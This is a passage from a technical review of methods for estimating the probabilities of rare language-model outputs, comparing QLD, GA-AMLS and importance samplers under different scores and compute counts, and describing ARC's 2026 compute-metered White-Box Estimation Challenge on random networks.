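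Researchers could separate these causes without another reference run. They would add the old QLD code's estimates to the saved estimates of all the methods and score each set five ways: raw, with only a shared floor in place of zeros, with only the best constant factor, with both, and with the full fit. The combined version is needed because a floor can change which factor is best. If the importance samplers recovered most of their lead with the floor alone, zeros would be the main cause. If QLD improved most with the factor alone, the main cause would be its overestimates. The difference between the two versions of QLD would measure the bug's effect. Running the old code on all 5,926 targets would take a little over two hours, based on the 1.3 seconds per target that Parulekar and Liu report for the two-layer model.

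### Errors that more computation doesn't remove

Each of Parulekar and Liu's main scores for GA-AMLS comes from one run per target, so some of the errors might be due to chance. But when they ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times on each of 264 targets, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors. They used 24 targets, spread over the range of probabilities, for each of ten combinations of model and inputs, plus 24 targets that GA-AMLS had badly underestimated, chosen before the repeats. Within each combination, the median standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 orders of magnitude for GA-AMLS and 0.04 for QLD.

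This is good evidence that averaging several runs would barely help. But both methods start from 65,536 stored activations, which Parulekar and Liu generated once for each model and input distribution. If the five runs shared them, as seems likely, the check doesn't measure how much the estimates would change with a fresh set. Parulekar and Liu also didn't repeat ITGIS or MHIS, whose estimates may vary more between runs, since one run may find a group of triggering inputs that another misses.

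Giving QLD more activations doesn't remove its errors either. Wu and Hilton found that its loss levels off above those of the importance samplers, so the remaining error is bias. This bias must vary from target to target, because the fit would correct any error that could be removed by stretching the estimates or rescaling them by a constant factor.

A much larger budget would probably widen importance sampling's lead under the fitted score, because QLD's loss can't fall below the plateau unless someone changes the method. Importance sampling is unbiased in principle, so its loss can keep falling as samples are added, though perhaps slowly if the sampler rarely reaches some of the triggering inputs.

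Parulekar and Liu looked for the cause of GA-AMLS's severe underestimates. One possible cause was the Markov chain that moves activations around within each stage, because a chain that moves too slowly leaves the samples too similar. But the chain accepted about 57% of proposed moves, the rate they aimed for, even in runs that ended with severe underestimates. In the runs they plotted, the scores also stopped resembling earlier ones within about 9 to 13 steps, out of 900 per stage.

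The fitted distribution is the more likely cause. GA-AMLS assumes that the coordinates of an activation, once rescaled to be uncorrelated, are independent. If extreme values in a real network tend to occur together, the fitted distribution makes such activations much too rare. Parulekar and Liu tried a version in which all coordinates share one heavy tail, so that they can be extreme together. On 12 hard hex targets, the number of estimates at least a thousand times too low fell from one to none. A change of one target is weak evidence, but the test does address the independence assumption. QLD also assumes independence, so it is open to the same error.

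### Changing ε and dropping the rarest targets

The comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD barely depends on ε. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS stayed ahead of QLD on the one- and four-layer models at every ε that Parulekar and Liu tried, and the two methods stayed tied on the two-layer model. At α = 2, QLD had the lowest loss at the ε they use and at every larger value they tried.

The importance samplers' scores are more sensitive to ε, because ε determines the penalty for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu note that the samplers' ranking against the other methods changes at the largest values of ε. If ε were a hundred times larger, even an estimator that always returned zero would score about 54 on the one-layer model at α = 1.5, which is better than QLD's score of about 67. But that ε is far above the limit set by Parulekar and Liu's bound. The value they use at α = 1.5 is already at the limit, and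 a smaller one would only increase the penalty for zeros.

Parulekar and Liu also checked the effect of noise in the reference probabilities by repeating the comparison without targets that had fewer than 20 hits in the reference run, and then without those with fewer than 50. GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD uniformly at α = 1.5. The table, recalculated from their results for separate ranges of hits, gives every target equal weight.

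| Model | Targets included | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | All | 67 | 17 |
| One layer | At least 20 hits | 45 | 17 |
| One layer | At least 50 hits | 37 | 17 |
| Two layers | All | 53 | 40 |
| Two layers | At least 20 hits | 38 | 45 |
| Two layers | At least 50 hits | 31 | 51 |
| Four layers | All | 47 | 21 |
| Four layers | At least 20 hits | 34 | 22 |
| Four layers | At least 50 hits | 27 | 23 |

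The filter changes the result because it removes the targets that QLD overestimates most. Noise in the references does not explain GA-AMLS's lead. Even at five hits, the noise is typically a factor of only about 1.6, far too little to produce losses of 139 for QLD and 18 for GA-AMLS on the same targets.

It also leaves the targets for which an estimate of zero gives the largest loss, up to about 3,400 at α = 1.5. On the two-layer model, GA-AMLS has an average loss of 89 on the 516 targets with at least 2,000 hits, compared with about 18 on the rarest group. Fourteen estimates near zero, for targets close to 10⁻⁵, would be enough to produce that average of 89. Parulekar and Liu conclude that GA-AMLS's advantage is concentrated among rare events. Part of this pattern comes from the loss function, which gives a loss over a hundred times as large for the same failure on a common target as on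 a rare one.

Giving rarer targets more weight has the opposite effect. When Parulekar and Liu did this and kept α at 1.5, GA-AMLS still outperformed QLD, even among targets with at least 50 hits.

### Which comparisons hold under every score

The most stable result is the effect of model size on importance sampling. ITGIS does better than MHIS on the one-layer model and worse on the four-layer model, whether the score is the fitted Itakura–Saito loss or the raw loss at either value of α. ITGIS also gets worse with each increase in model size on all three losses. On the two-layer model the two methods are close, and which one does better depends on the loss.

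QLD has no such consistent trend. Its fitted loss rises from 1.70 to 2.16 as the models grow, while its raw loss at α = 1.5 falls from 67 to 47. In larger models, QLD may overestimate less but also distinguish targets less well, though the change of code between the two papers could also be responsible.

How importance sampling compares with activation methods depends on whether the estimates are fitted first. The fitted ranking is the better guide for a researcher choosing which approach to develop, because a constant factor is easier to correct than a lack of information. On that evidence, the negative result for ARC's approach stands, even though QLD places higher in the raw ranking, since QLD's raw estimates score worse than a constant estimate. An auditor who has to use raw estimates has little reason to trust any of the four methods without first checking it on more common outputs of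 the same model.

Neither GA-AMLS nor QLD is better under every score. Which is better depends on how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate and, at α = 1.5, also on the mix of targets.

The two papers also leave open how GA-AMLS compares with importance sampling after a fit. If its errors were lognormal, with the standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude that it achieved on its best inputs, correcting a constant factor would leave an Itakura–Saito loss of 1.3, lower than the 1.65 that MHIS averages on the two-layer model. But the same calculation for QLD, using its best standard deviation of 0.6, gives 0.95, while its measured average on that model was 2.09. A method's best inputs are a poor guide to its average, so the comparison requires running the fit on GA-AMLS's estimates.

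## What counts as equal compute

A comparison of estimators is only fair if they use similar amounts of compute. Wu and Hilton gave every method a nominal budget of 2¹⁶ = 65,536 model calls. But a call takes more compute when the method also needs a gradient, some methods reuse one set of calls for every target, and others do most of their computation outside the model. When all of this is counted, GA-AMLS takes about 800 times as much compute as QLD to estimate 256 targets on the two-layer model.

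### Recounting the 65,536 calls

Wu and Hilton wanted a budget too small for naive sampling but large enough for QLD, at its best, to reach the rarest targets. The range of such budgets is narrow, because naive sampling needs 100,000 runs to produce one hit on average at p = 10⁻⁵, and QLD needs about 32,000 in its best case at p = 10⁻⁹.

QLD and GLD use exactly 65,536 forward passes, in which the model turns an input into logits. ITGIS and MHIS also need backward passes, which compute how the target's score would respond to changes in the input. By the usual rule of thumb, a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes. MHIS also generates and discards 32,768 burn-in samples before the 65,536 it keeps.

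| Method | Samples | Cost in forward passes, one target | Cost in forward passes, 256 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLD, model runs only | 65,536 | 65,536 | 65,536 |
| ITGIS | 65,536 | 197,000 | 50 million |
| MHIS | 98,304 | 295,000 | 75 million |

The rule of thumb may be too high here. It comes from training, where a backward pass computes gradients for the weights as well as for the internal values. ITGIS and MHIS don't need the weight gradients, and skipping them roughly halves the compute for the backward pass. ITGIS would then use twice its nominal budget instead of three times, and MHIS three times instead of 4.5. Parulekar and Liu report 6.9 × 10¹³ FLOPs per target for MHIS, counting backward passes, and 2.3 × 10¹³ for ITGIS, not counting them. That ratio of 3.0 is consistent with the lower estimate, but it would also be consistent with the rule of thumb if their count left out the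 burn-in.

Neither count includes tuning. Wu and Hilton chose the samplers' temperatures by trying nine values on 100 tokens, for 900 estimates in total. Repeating a sweep of that size for every model and input distribution would take about 3.5 times as much compute as the 256 estimates that count towards the score. Users can skip the sweep if they can keep the published temperatures, but they probably need to run it for a new model.

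### Sharing runs between targets

The last column of the table differs so much between methods because QLD uses the same 65,536 activations for every target, whereas ITGIS and MHIS start afresh for each one. Naive sampling can also share its runs across targets. Even at the nominal 65,536 runs per target, the budgets for 256 targets add up to 2²⁴ runs, or 16.8 million. In that many runs, a one-in-a-million token would appear about 17 times, so naive sampling would estimate its probability with a relative error of 24%. A token with p = 10⁻⁷ would have an 81% chance of appearing at least once, but a token with p = 10⁻⁹ would have only a 1.7% chance.

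Importance sampling could also share more computation across targets than it does. ITGIS can compute the exact probability of every input under each distribution it samples from, so a researcher could pool the samples from all 256 targets, treat them as draws from one mixture distribution, and reweight every hit on every target. An input sampled for "tree" that produced "forest" would then help estimate both probabilities. This is harder for MHIS, which can compute its sampling probabilities only up to a constant factor.

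Whether methods should be allowed to share runs across targets depends on what the user wants to know. Someone scanning the whole vocabulary for unexpected outputs can share runs, and a benchmark for that use should let naive sampling do the same. Someone worried about one specific failure has only one target, so there is nothing to share. The second case is closer to ARC's concern with catastrophic behaviour, and if the benchmark is meant to represent it, the 256 tokens are separate instances of the same problem. Wu and Hilton give each target its own budget, which is then reasonable for the importance samplers but makes their results a poor guide to the best way of scanning a vocabulary.

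### How good a stand-in is the best constant?

Wu and Hilton used the best constant instead of naive sampling, although 65,536 runs would find a target with probability 10⁻⁵ at least once nearly half the time. If targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, naive sampling finds about a fifth of those above 10⁻⁶ and about 16 of all 256 targets (6%).

Those few hits improve the score a little. Suppose the naive sampling estimate is the average value of p given the number of hits, which is small but positive when there are no hits. The expected Itakura–Saito loss is then about 2.24, compared with 2.39 for the best constant. The fit that Wu and Hilton applied to the other methods would give naive sampling nearly the same advantage over the constant.

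The constant is therefore a good stand-in for naive sampling at the nominal budget, and using it changes little for ITGIS, MHIS or QLD. It matters for GLD, which beats the constant by only 3% to 5%. Naive sampling itself would beat the constant by about 6%, so GLD may be no better than naive sampling, the method it was meant to improve on.

### What GA-AMLS costs

GA-AMLS uses even fewer model calls than the importance samplers, and the same number as QLD. It reuses one stored pool of 65,536 activations for every target, and otherwise uses only the last step of the network, which turns an activation into logits.

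The FLOP counts are very different. For the two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu report about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per target for GA-AMLS and 3.3 × 10¹² for QLD. A rough calculation supports the order of magnitude of the GA-AMLS figure. GA-AMLS moves 2,000 activations through 900 steps at each stage and keeps the best 40% each time, so reaching p = 10⁻⁷ takes about 18 stages and 32 million steps. Computing the 48,262 logits at each step takes about 5 × 10⁷ FLOPs, which gives a total of 1.6 × 10¹⁵, about half the reported figure.

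At 3.5 × 10⁸ FLOPs per forward pass, one GA-AMLS estimate takes as much compute as about eight million naive samples. Running 256 estimates takes as much as roughly two billion samples, nearly half of the 2³² used for the reference probabilities. Anyone with enough compute to run GA-AMLS on every target therefore has nearly enough to measure the probabilities directly.

The next table shows how naive sampling would score with the same FLOPs as each method, under the same assumptions as before. For comparison, the best constant would score 2.39. The last column gives the losses that Wu and Hilton measured on the two-layer model after their fit. Their targets are slightly rarer than they would be under an even spread, so naive sampling's real scores would be a little higher than those in the table.

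| Method whose compute naive sampling gets | Naive runs, one target | Naive loss | Naive runs, 256 targets | Naive loss | The method's own loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | 75,000 | 2.2 | 2.5 million | 0.9 | 2.09 |
| ITGIS | 197,000 | 2.0 | 50 million | 0.2 | 1.70 |
| MHIS | 295,000 | 1.9 | 75 million | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| GA-AMLS | 8 million | 0.6 | 2 billion | 0.02 | Not measured |

For a single target, ITGIS, MHIS and QLD all beat naive sampling after the recount, though QLD's lead is small. For 256 targets, naive sampling easily beats all three. Sharing its runs among about ten targets, with compute counted at the nominal rate, would be enough to bring its loss down to 1.5, the same as the importance samplers'. Most of this gain comes from the more common targets. With 50 million runs, naive sampling would still miss a token with p = 10⁻⁹ about 95% of the time, so it can't replace the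 other methods when only the rarest outputs matter.

The case for GA-AMLS is weaker, because naive sampling with the same FLOPs would score about 0.6 even on a single target, well below the 1.3 that GA-AMLS might reach after a fit on its best inputs. On this benchmark, its compute would probably be better used for naive sampling.

Two things could change that. First, GA-AMLS probably runs much longer than it needs to, with 900 steps per stage. Cutting the number of steps tenfold would add some random error, but the method's random error is already far smaller than its errors from target to target. Naive sampling with a tenth of the compute would score about 1.4, so the two methods might then be roughly level.

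The comparison also depends on the size of the model. The compute for a GA-AMLS step depends on the network's width and vocabulary size, while the compute for a forward pass also depends on the number of layers and the length of the input. If GA-AMLS needed as many steps as before on a model with seven billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and the same vocabulary, one estimate would use as much compute as about 60,000 forward passes on inputs of 25 tokens, which is close to Wu and Hilton's nominal budget. On prompts of 1,000 tokens, it would use as much as 1,500 forward passes. The audit on a two-layer model therefore greatly overstates the relative compute GA-AMLS needs on large models, although nobody has shown that the method is accurate there.

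### Calls, FLOPs and seconds

The gap between GA-AMLS and the other methods is smaller in seconds than in FLOPs. Parulekar and Liu report median times per target of 408 seconds for GA-AMLS, 132 for MHIS, 72 for ITGIS and 1.3 for QLD. GA-AMLS uses over 100 times as many FLOPs as ITGIS by their count, which includes only forward passes, or about 40 times as many if backward passes are included. But it takes less than six times as long. GA-AMLS moves 2,000 activations at once through large matrix multiplications, which modern processors handle efficiently. The importance samplers must process one batch of inputs before choosing the next, and short inputs to a tiny model leave much of the processor idle. Even so, running GA-AMLS on all 1,951 targets for the two-layer model would take about nine days.

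Each way of counting is fair in some circumstances.

| Convention | What it leaves out | Where it is fair |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | Backward passes and work outside the model | Forward-only methods on a model whose own runs dominate the cost |
| FLOPs | Idle processors and time spent moving data | Comparing algorithms independently of code and hardware |
| Seconds | Whether a difference is due to the method or the code | Choosing between finished programs on a given machine |
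| Cost per target | Savings from shared runs | An audit for one specific failure |
| Amortised cost | The full price of the first target | A scan of many outputs on the same inputs |
| Setup excluded | Tuning, training and the search for examples | Settings that carry over unchanged to new problems |

Amortising the shared pool of activations over many targets makes QLD appear to need much less compute than it does for a single target. Parulekar and Liu report 3.3 × 10¹² FLOPs for QLD, excluding the pool, which takes another 2.3 × 10¹³. Spread over 256 targets, the pool adds only about 3% to the reported figure, but for one target it raises the total to about eight times that figure.

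A simple rule for equalising compute can also go wrong. When tuning GA-AMLS, Parulekar and Liu compared samplers that use gradients with one that moves at random, and gave the random one 1,500 steps to the others' 750 to allow for the extra compute that gradients need. For the sampler they eventually chose, this allowance was much too large. That sampler's gradient comes from a short formula for the fitted distribution and takes almost no compute compared with calculating 48,262 logits, so the random sampler had about twice as much compute. The random sampler's tuning loss was still about twice as high in the median case, which makes the chosen sampler's advantage more convincing.

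### Setup costs and claimed savings

Many papers report how much less compute a method needs than naive sampling, and the size of the reduction depends on what they count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* counts samples. For most queries, importance sampling with 1,000 replies gave about the same estimate as naive sampling with 10,000. But reweighting a reply requires its probability under the original model, which takes a second pass to compute, so the tenfold reduction in samples is closer to a fivefold reduction in FLOPs.

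The same method also needs examples of the harmful behaviour to build its sampler, and Yang and colleagues point out that finding these can itself be a rare-event problem. Suppose a method needs 20 examples of a failure with p = 10⁻⁴. Finding them by naive sampling takes about 200,000 replies, and the 20 hits already give an estimate of p with a relative error of 22%. The setup takes much less compute if the examples can come from a different query or from an unsafe model.

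Yang and colleagues' own method doesn't need examples, but it has to train a modified copy of the model for each event. They count the compute for both training and sampling and still report an average gain of over 800 times for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, where each event is a given token appearing in the output. This count is stricter than most, but the average gain depends heavily on the rarest events. If the method used the same compute and reached the same accuracy for every event, its gain at 10⁻⁹ would be 100 times its gain at 10⁻⁷.

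Some estimators save compute by using information that sampling has already produced. When a language model samples a reply, it computes the probability of every possible next token before picking one. In *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) replace the outcome at each step with its average over all the tokens the model could have picked. This keeps the estimate unbiased and often reduces its variance. For the expected number of times a short phrase appears, they report about 99% less variance than naive sampling in the median case, after adjusting for compute. A learned version, applied to an importance sampler for rare events, reduced variance by a median of only 12%. That was still equivalent to about 900,000 extra generations, because the original experiment was so large. The method can't help on Wu and Hilton's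 benchmark, where only the input is random.

### Variance multiplied by cost

The standard way to combine precision and cost in one number is work-normalised variance, the variance of one run multiplied by the cost of that run. If a run has variance σ² and costs τ, a budget of c pays for c/τ runs, and the average of those runs has variance

σ² / (c/τ) = σ²τ / c

At any budget, the method with the smaller work-normalised variance, σ²τ, gives the more precise answer. Glynn and Whitt (1992), in *The Asymptotic Efficiency of Simulation Estimators*, trace the idea to a 1964 book by Hammersley and Handscomb, which defines efficiency as inversely proportional to variance times labour. Glynn and Whitt derive this measure from a more general framework that adds the cost of computing an estimate to the cost of acting on it. That total is usually too hard to calculate for a particular budget, but they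 prove a limit theorem that supports using σ²τ as the budget grows. For an unbiased method, the square of the engineers' unit coefficient of variation is the work-normalised variance divided by p², with work measured in calls.

In the running example, naive sampling has a relative variance of 1,000,000 per run, and each run takes one forward pass. Suppose an importance sampler has a relative variance of 1,000 per run, and each run takes three forward passes. Multiplying variance by forward passes gives 1,000,000 for naive sampling and 3,000 for the importance sampler, so the importance sampler is about 333 times as efficient.

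That figure excludes the compute used for setup. If finding a good sampling distribution takes as much compute as 100,000 forward passes, the advantage depends on the accuracy required and on the number of targets.

| Task | Naive sampling | Importance sampling | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target, relative error 100% | 1 million | 103,000 | 10 times |
| One target, relative error 10% | 100 million | 400,000 | 250 times |
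| 256 targets, relative error 10% | 100 million | 102 million | None |

Compute is in forward passes, and the last row is for 256 targets that all have p = 10⁻⁶ and the same input distribution. A method can therefore be hundreds of times as efficient as naive sampling on one target but no more efficient on many.

Bias is a more serious problem, because work-normalised variance doesn't include it. Repeated runs of QLD typically differ by at most 0.04 orders of magnitude, or about 9%. To match that precision at p = 10⁻⁷, naive sampling would need over a billion runs, while QLD's calculation for one target takes about as much compute as 9,500 runs. By work-normalised variance, QLD would be over 100,000 times as efficient. But on some inputs its typical estimate is hundreds of times too high. Using mean squared error instead of variance would include the bias, but the product of error and compute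 would then grow with the budget, because extra runs don't reduce bias.

### Plotting error against compute

Benchmarks should report a curve of error against compute, because no single number works for every budget. *Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting* (2023) evaluates a splitting method this way, comparing squared error with computational complexity. The method replaces some evaluations of a compute-intensive score with an approximation that takes less compute, so the number of evaluations alone would be a poor measure of the compute it uses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also plots error against budget, but measures the budget in samples.

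For the small transformers, the horizontal axis could run from about 2¹² to 2³⁰ forward-pass equivalents. Setup would move the start of a method's curve to the right, and bias would make the curve level off. QLD's curve levels off above the losses of the importance samplers, so giving it the extra compute that ITGIS and MHIS used would not have changed the ranking of the three methods. For GA-AMLS, a curve would show how much accuracy it loses by taking fewer than 900 steps.

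Every plot should show naive sampling's curve instead of the best constant. This requires no new runs, because the number of hits follows a known distribution given the reference probability. The benchmark could include two curves for each method, one for a single target and one with runs shared among all targets. Common and rare targets should also have separate curves, since naive sampling can do very well at 10⁻⁶ with a budget that is useless at 10⁻⁹.

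A table should accompany the curves, listing the raw counts of forward passes, backward passes and other FLOPs, the time in seconds and the processor used, with tuning and setup on separate lines. Readers could then work out how much compute an estimator would need on their own model. Enforcing a compute budget is harder than reporting one. A 2026 contest on random networks enforces its budget by metering the compute of every entry.

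## A compute-metered contest on random networks

In 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine-learning contests, ran a competition with a strictly enforced compute budget. Entrants had to estimate the average activations of random, untrained networks more accurately than sampling could with the same FLOPs. The contest grew out of research on estimating the probabilities of rare events, though it didn't involve rare events itself.

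### The standard of matching sampling

A probability is the average of an output that is always 0 or 1, so ARC treats low probability estimation as a special case of estimating a network's average output. If the output of one random run has variance σ², the average of N = 1/ε² independent runs has an expected squared error of ε²σ². ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a "mechanistic" estimator can always achieve an error at least that low in at most a fixed multiple of the time those N runs take.

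"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure and doesn't assume that the inputs it has checked are typical. Suppose a simple argument implies that a network with n-bit inputs has an average output of zero, but the network outputs 1 on all hundred inputs tried. A sampler would estimate the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator with no other information would estimate it at 100/2ⁿ, because the hundred results are no reason to change the estimate of zero for the remaining inputs.

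To do better, the estimator needs an explanation of the network's structure. ARC allows this explanation to be about as long as the list of weights. The explanation could simply contain the answer, so ARC adds a second input, the context, and requires the estimator to be accurate on average over random contexts. There are too many contexts for the explanation to list an answer for each.

ARC asks only that a method match sampling, because some networks have little structure to exploit. If the output depends on ten input bits in an arbitrary way, there are 1,024 cases to check, and with 512 runs even the best method is only somewhat more accurate than sampling. ARC had still hoped to prove a small advantage in every case. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes the conjecture that a method's squared errors at successive budgets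 could add up to a finite total. For sampling they add up to σ²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which grows without limit. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to one version of this conjecture, which makes the main version very likely false but does not refute the weaker matching principle.

Matching sampling is a very weak requirement for rare events, because an estimator that always returns zero meets it whenever naive sampling would get less than one hit on average. The requirement is demanding only at budgets large enough for naive sampling to work. ARC hopes that a mechanistic method that matches sampling everywhere will far outperform sampling on networks with a lot of structure.

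### Following a distribution through the layers

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) beats the standard for one family of networks. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not Gabriel Wu of Wu and Hilton.) An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each entry of the result. Here the function is usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The weights are independent normal variables with variance 2/n, where n is the width, and the inputs are standard normal.

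The method estimates the distribution of values at each layer from the weights, without running the network on any input. Before the first ReLU, every value is exactly normal, with a standard deviation s that follows from the weights. After the ReLU, its average is s/√(2π), or about 0.4s. Each value in the second layer is a weighted sum of n such outputs, so its average is also known exactly. Because the sum has many terms, its distribution is close to normal. The method then calculates how the next ReLU changes a nearly normal distribution, and repeats this to the last layer.

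The method describes each distribution of activations by its cumulants. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the third measure skewness. All cumulants above the second are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations are from normal. In wide networks, tracking one more order of cumulants divides the squared error by about n and multiplies the compute by about n. Sampling has the same tradeoff, so the basic method scales no better. But from the third order upwards, Wu and colleagues can store the cumulants in a factored form that saves another factor of n.

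This version provably reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof covers fixed-depth networks with polynomial activations instead of ReLU, and accuracies for which sampling would need at least about n² runs. The error is averaged over random weights, so the proof gives no guarantee for any one network.

In tests on ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the factored versions had about 1,000 times less error than sampling with the same FLOPs. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, they had more error than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order tracked. Sampling error doesn't grow with depth in this way.

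The FLOP counts are partly hypothetical. Cumulant tables contain many repeated entries, and Wu and colleagues exclude the resulting redundant work from their counts, although their code still does it. The method often loses to sampling when compute is measured in seconds. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes this to code that nobody has seriously optimised.

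### Estimating threshold events

For the rare-event test, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a four-layer network with a function that returns 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that this input exceeds 3, which varies with the random weights. They tracked cumulants up to the third order, using about as much compute as 5,695 naive samples.

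With that many samples, naive sampling is worse than answering zero once p falls below 1/5,695, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30%. Naive sampling would need about 6.3 million runs to do as well, or 1,100 times the compute. Cumulant propagation beat every baseline until p fell to around 2 × 10⁻⁸. For even rarer events, no method was much better than answering zero.

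One baseline, like GLD, fitted a normal distribution to sampled values of the threshold's input. Another also estimated the third cumulant from samples. For probabilities below 1/5,695, the second did better than the first, and cumulant propagation did better than both. Skewness therefore matters in the tail, and computing it from the weights was more accurate than estimating it from samples.

This is the best evidence so far that analysing a network's internals can beat sampling on rare events. The error measure includes bias, and the methods compared used nearly equal FLOPs. The test is less informative about the rarest events in each band of p, because Wu and colleagues averaged squared errors within bands spanning a factor of ten. A network at the top of a band can contribute 100 times as much squared error as one at the bottom. The test also used only 205 random seeds, or about 29 per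 band.

### The contest's rules

The White-Box Estimation Challenge returned to estimating ordinary averages. Each entry was a program that took the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated every neuron's average activation. Only the estimates for the last layer counted towards the ranking.

| | Warm-up | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width and depth | 256 × 8 | 256 × 32 | 1,024 × 16 |
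| FLOP budget per network | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Forward passes the budget buys | 65,000 | 65,000 | 65,536 |
| Computation outside the counter | Charged by time | Charged by time | Banned |

The third row follows from the compute needed for a forward pass, about 2n² FLOPs per layer. In every round, the budget equaled almost exactly the 2¹⁶ model calls that Wu and Hilton allowed. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) reports that the reference used about 15,000 times the budget, or roughly 10⁹ samples.

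Entrants did their arithmetic through flopscope, a library that counts every floating-point operation. In the first two rounds they could also use other software, and AIcrowd counted its running time against the budget at 10¹¹ FLOPs per second. At that rate, 2.7 seconds would use up the whole Phase 1 budget. However, the rate undercounts computation if the processor can do more than 10¹¹ useful operations per second outside the counter. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the Phase 2 rules banned compiled code, extra threads and anything else that computed without the counter, but allowed 0.4 seconds per network for loops and bookkeeping.

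The score for each network was

squared error × max(f, C/B)

where C is the compute used, B is the budget and f is a floor on the discount. Lower scores are better. For naive sampling, halving the number of runs doubles the expected squared error and halves C/B, so the expected score is the same at any budget share above the floor. The score is then proportional to work-normalised variance, except that it also includes bias.

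The floor on the multiplier was 0.5 in the rules of June 2026. It was lower by the end of Phase 1, when two leading entries had multipliers of 0.46 and 0.48, and *Everything we tried*, by the participant 504aldo, gives it as 0.1 for Phase 2. This change can reverse a ranking. ARC's example program for covariance propagation, which stops at the second cumulants, used 2.4% of the Phase 2 budget and had a squared error of 3.9 × 10⁻⁶. It scores 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ with a floor of 0.1, about three times better than plain sampling's 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, but would score 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ with a floor of 0.5, which is worse than plain sampling.

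A program that exceeded the budget or crashed was scored as if it had predicted zero for that network. Predicting zero gives a small squared error for the probability of a rare event, but a large one for average activations. Random initialisation keeps the average squared activation near 1, and in deep networks little of that is variance, so the squared error is also about 1. One such failure among 50 networks would add 0.02 to the average score, which is over 200,000 times the best scores in the published Phase 1 write-ups.

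### Sampling did better on deep networks and analysis on wide ones

According to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the organisers strongly expected the best possible methods to avoid sampling entirely. When AIcrowd launched Phase 2, it acknowledged that the leading methods in Phase 1 were mostly variations of sampling.

The final ranking depends on hidden networks generated after submissions close. AIcrowd scheduled the results for 1 October 2026, then extended Phase 2 to 17 October, and a participant wrote on the forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November. As of early December, the winners of both phases are unconfirmed. The scores below come from the public leaderboards and the entrants' own write-ups, so the final order may differ.

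| Round | Method | Score | Compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Phase 1 | Fixed set of inputs | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 times better |
| Phase 1 | Fixed set of inputs with an analytic correction | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 times better |
| Phase 1 | Analytic method | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 times worse |
| Phase 2 | Plain sampling | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | – |
| Phase 2 | Covariance propagation | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 times better |
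| Phase 2 | Third-order cumulant propagation | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 220 times better |

The best published Phase 1 entries replaced random inputs with carefully spaced ones. Doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, so a method only has to average over directions and can handle the input's length with a formula. The entry in the second row used such a design (skye_nygaard, 2026, *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*). A complete version has 129 sets of 256 perpendicular directions, each paired with its opposite, for 66,048 inputs in all. Lines from different sets always meet at the same angle.

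jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey compiled with the help of an LLM, describes a proof by another entrant that this design is nearly unbeatable. For infinitely wide networks of the same depth, no fixed set of that many inputs with nonnegative weights can reduce the error measure by more than about 0.02%. Further gains had to come from cheaper evaluation or from using the weights. Entrants did both. They skipped neurons that never fired in a small trial, and the entry in the third row used an analytic estimate for the first nine layers to correct its samples, which reduced its squared error by about 18%.

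Team Puffi, which submitted that entry, also submitted the purely analytic method in the fourth row. Its error on networks of this depth was 77% lower than that of Wu and colleagues' third-order method, but about eight times that of the fixed design.

AIcrowd then changed the networks from 32 layers of width 256 to 16 layers of width 1,024, explicitly to help methods like cumulant propagation. This cut the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64. If Wu and colleagues' conjecture about depth is right, the squared error of a third-order method would then fall by a factor of about 500. The published algorithm would have needed 3.7 times the Phase 2 compute budget, but 504aldo reduced this to a quarter of the budget and added an approximation of the fourth cumulants. Even if carefully spaced inputs kept their sevenfold advantage over plain sampling, this entry would beat them by a factor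 of about 30.

It was only around tenth on the public board on 10 September. The leaders' scores were about half as large, and 504aldo didn't know their methods. Pure sampling probably doesn't explain scores that low, but a hybrid might. Neither phase therefore shows that one approach is better in general. Sampling did better on narrow, deep networks, and analysis on wide, shallow ones.

### What the meter missed

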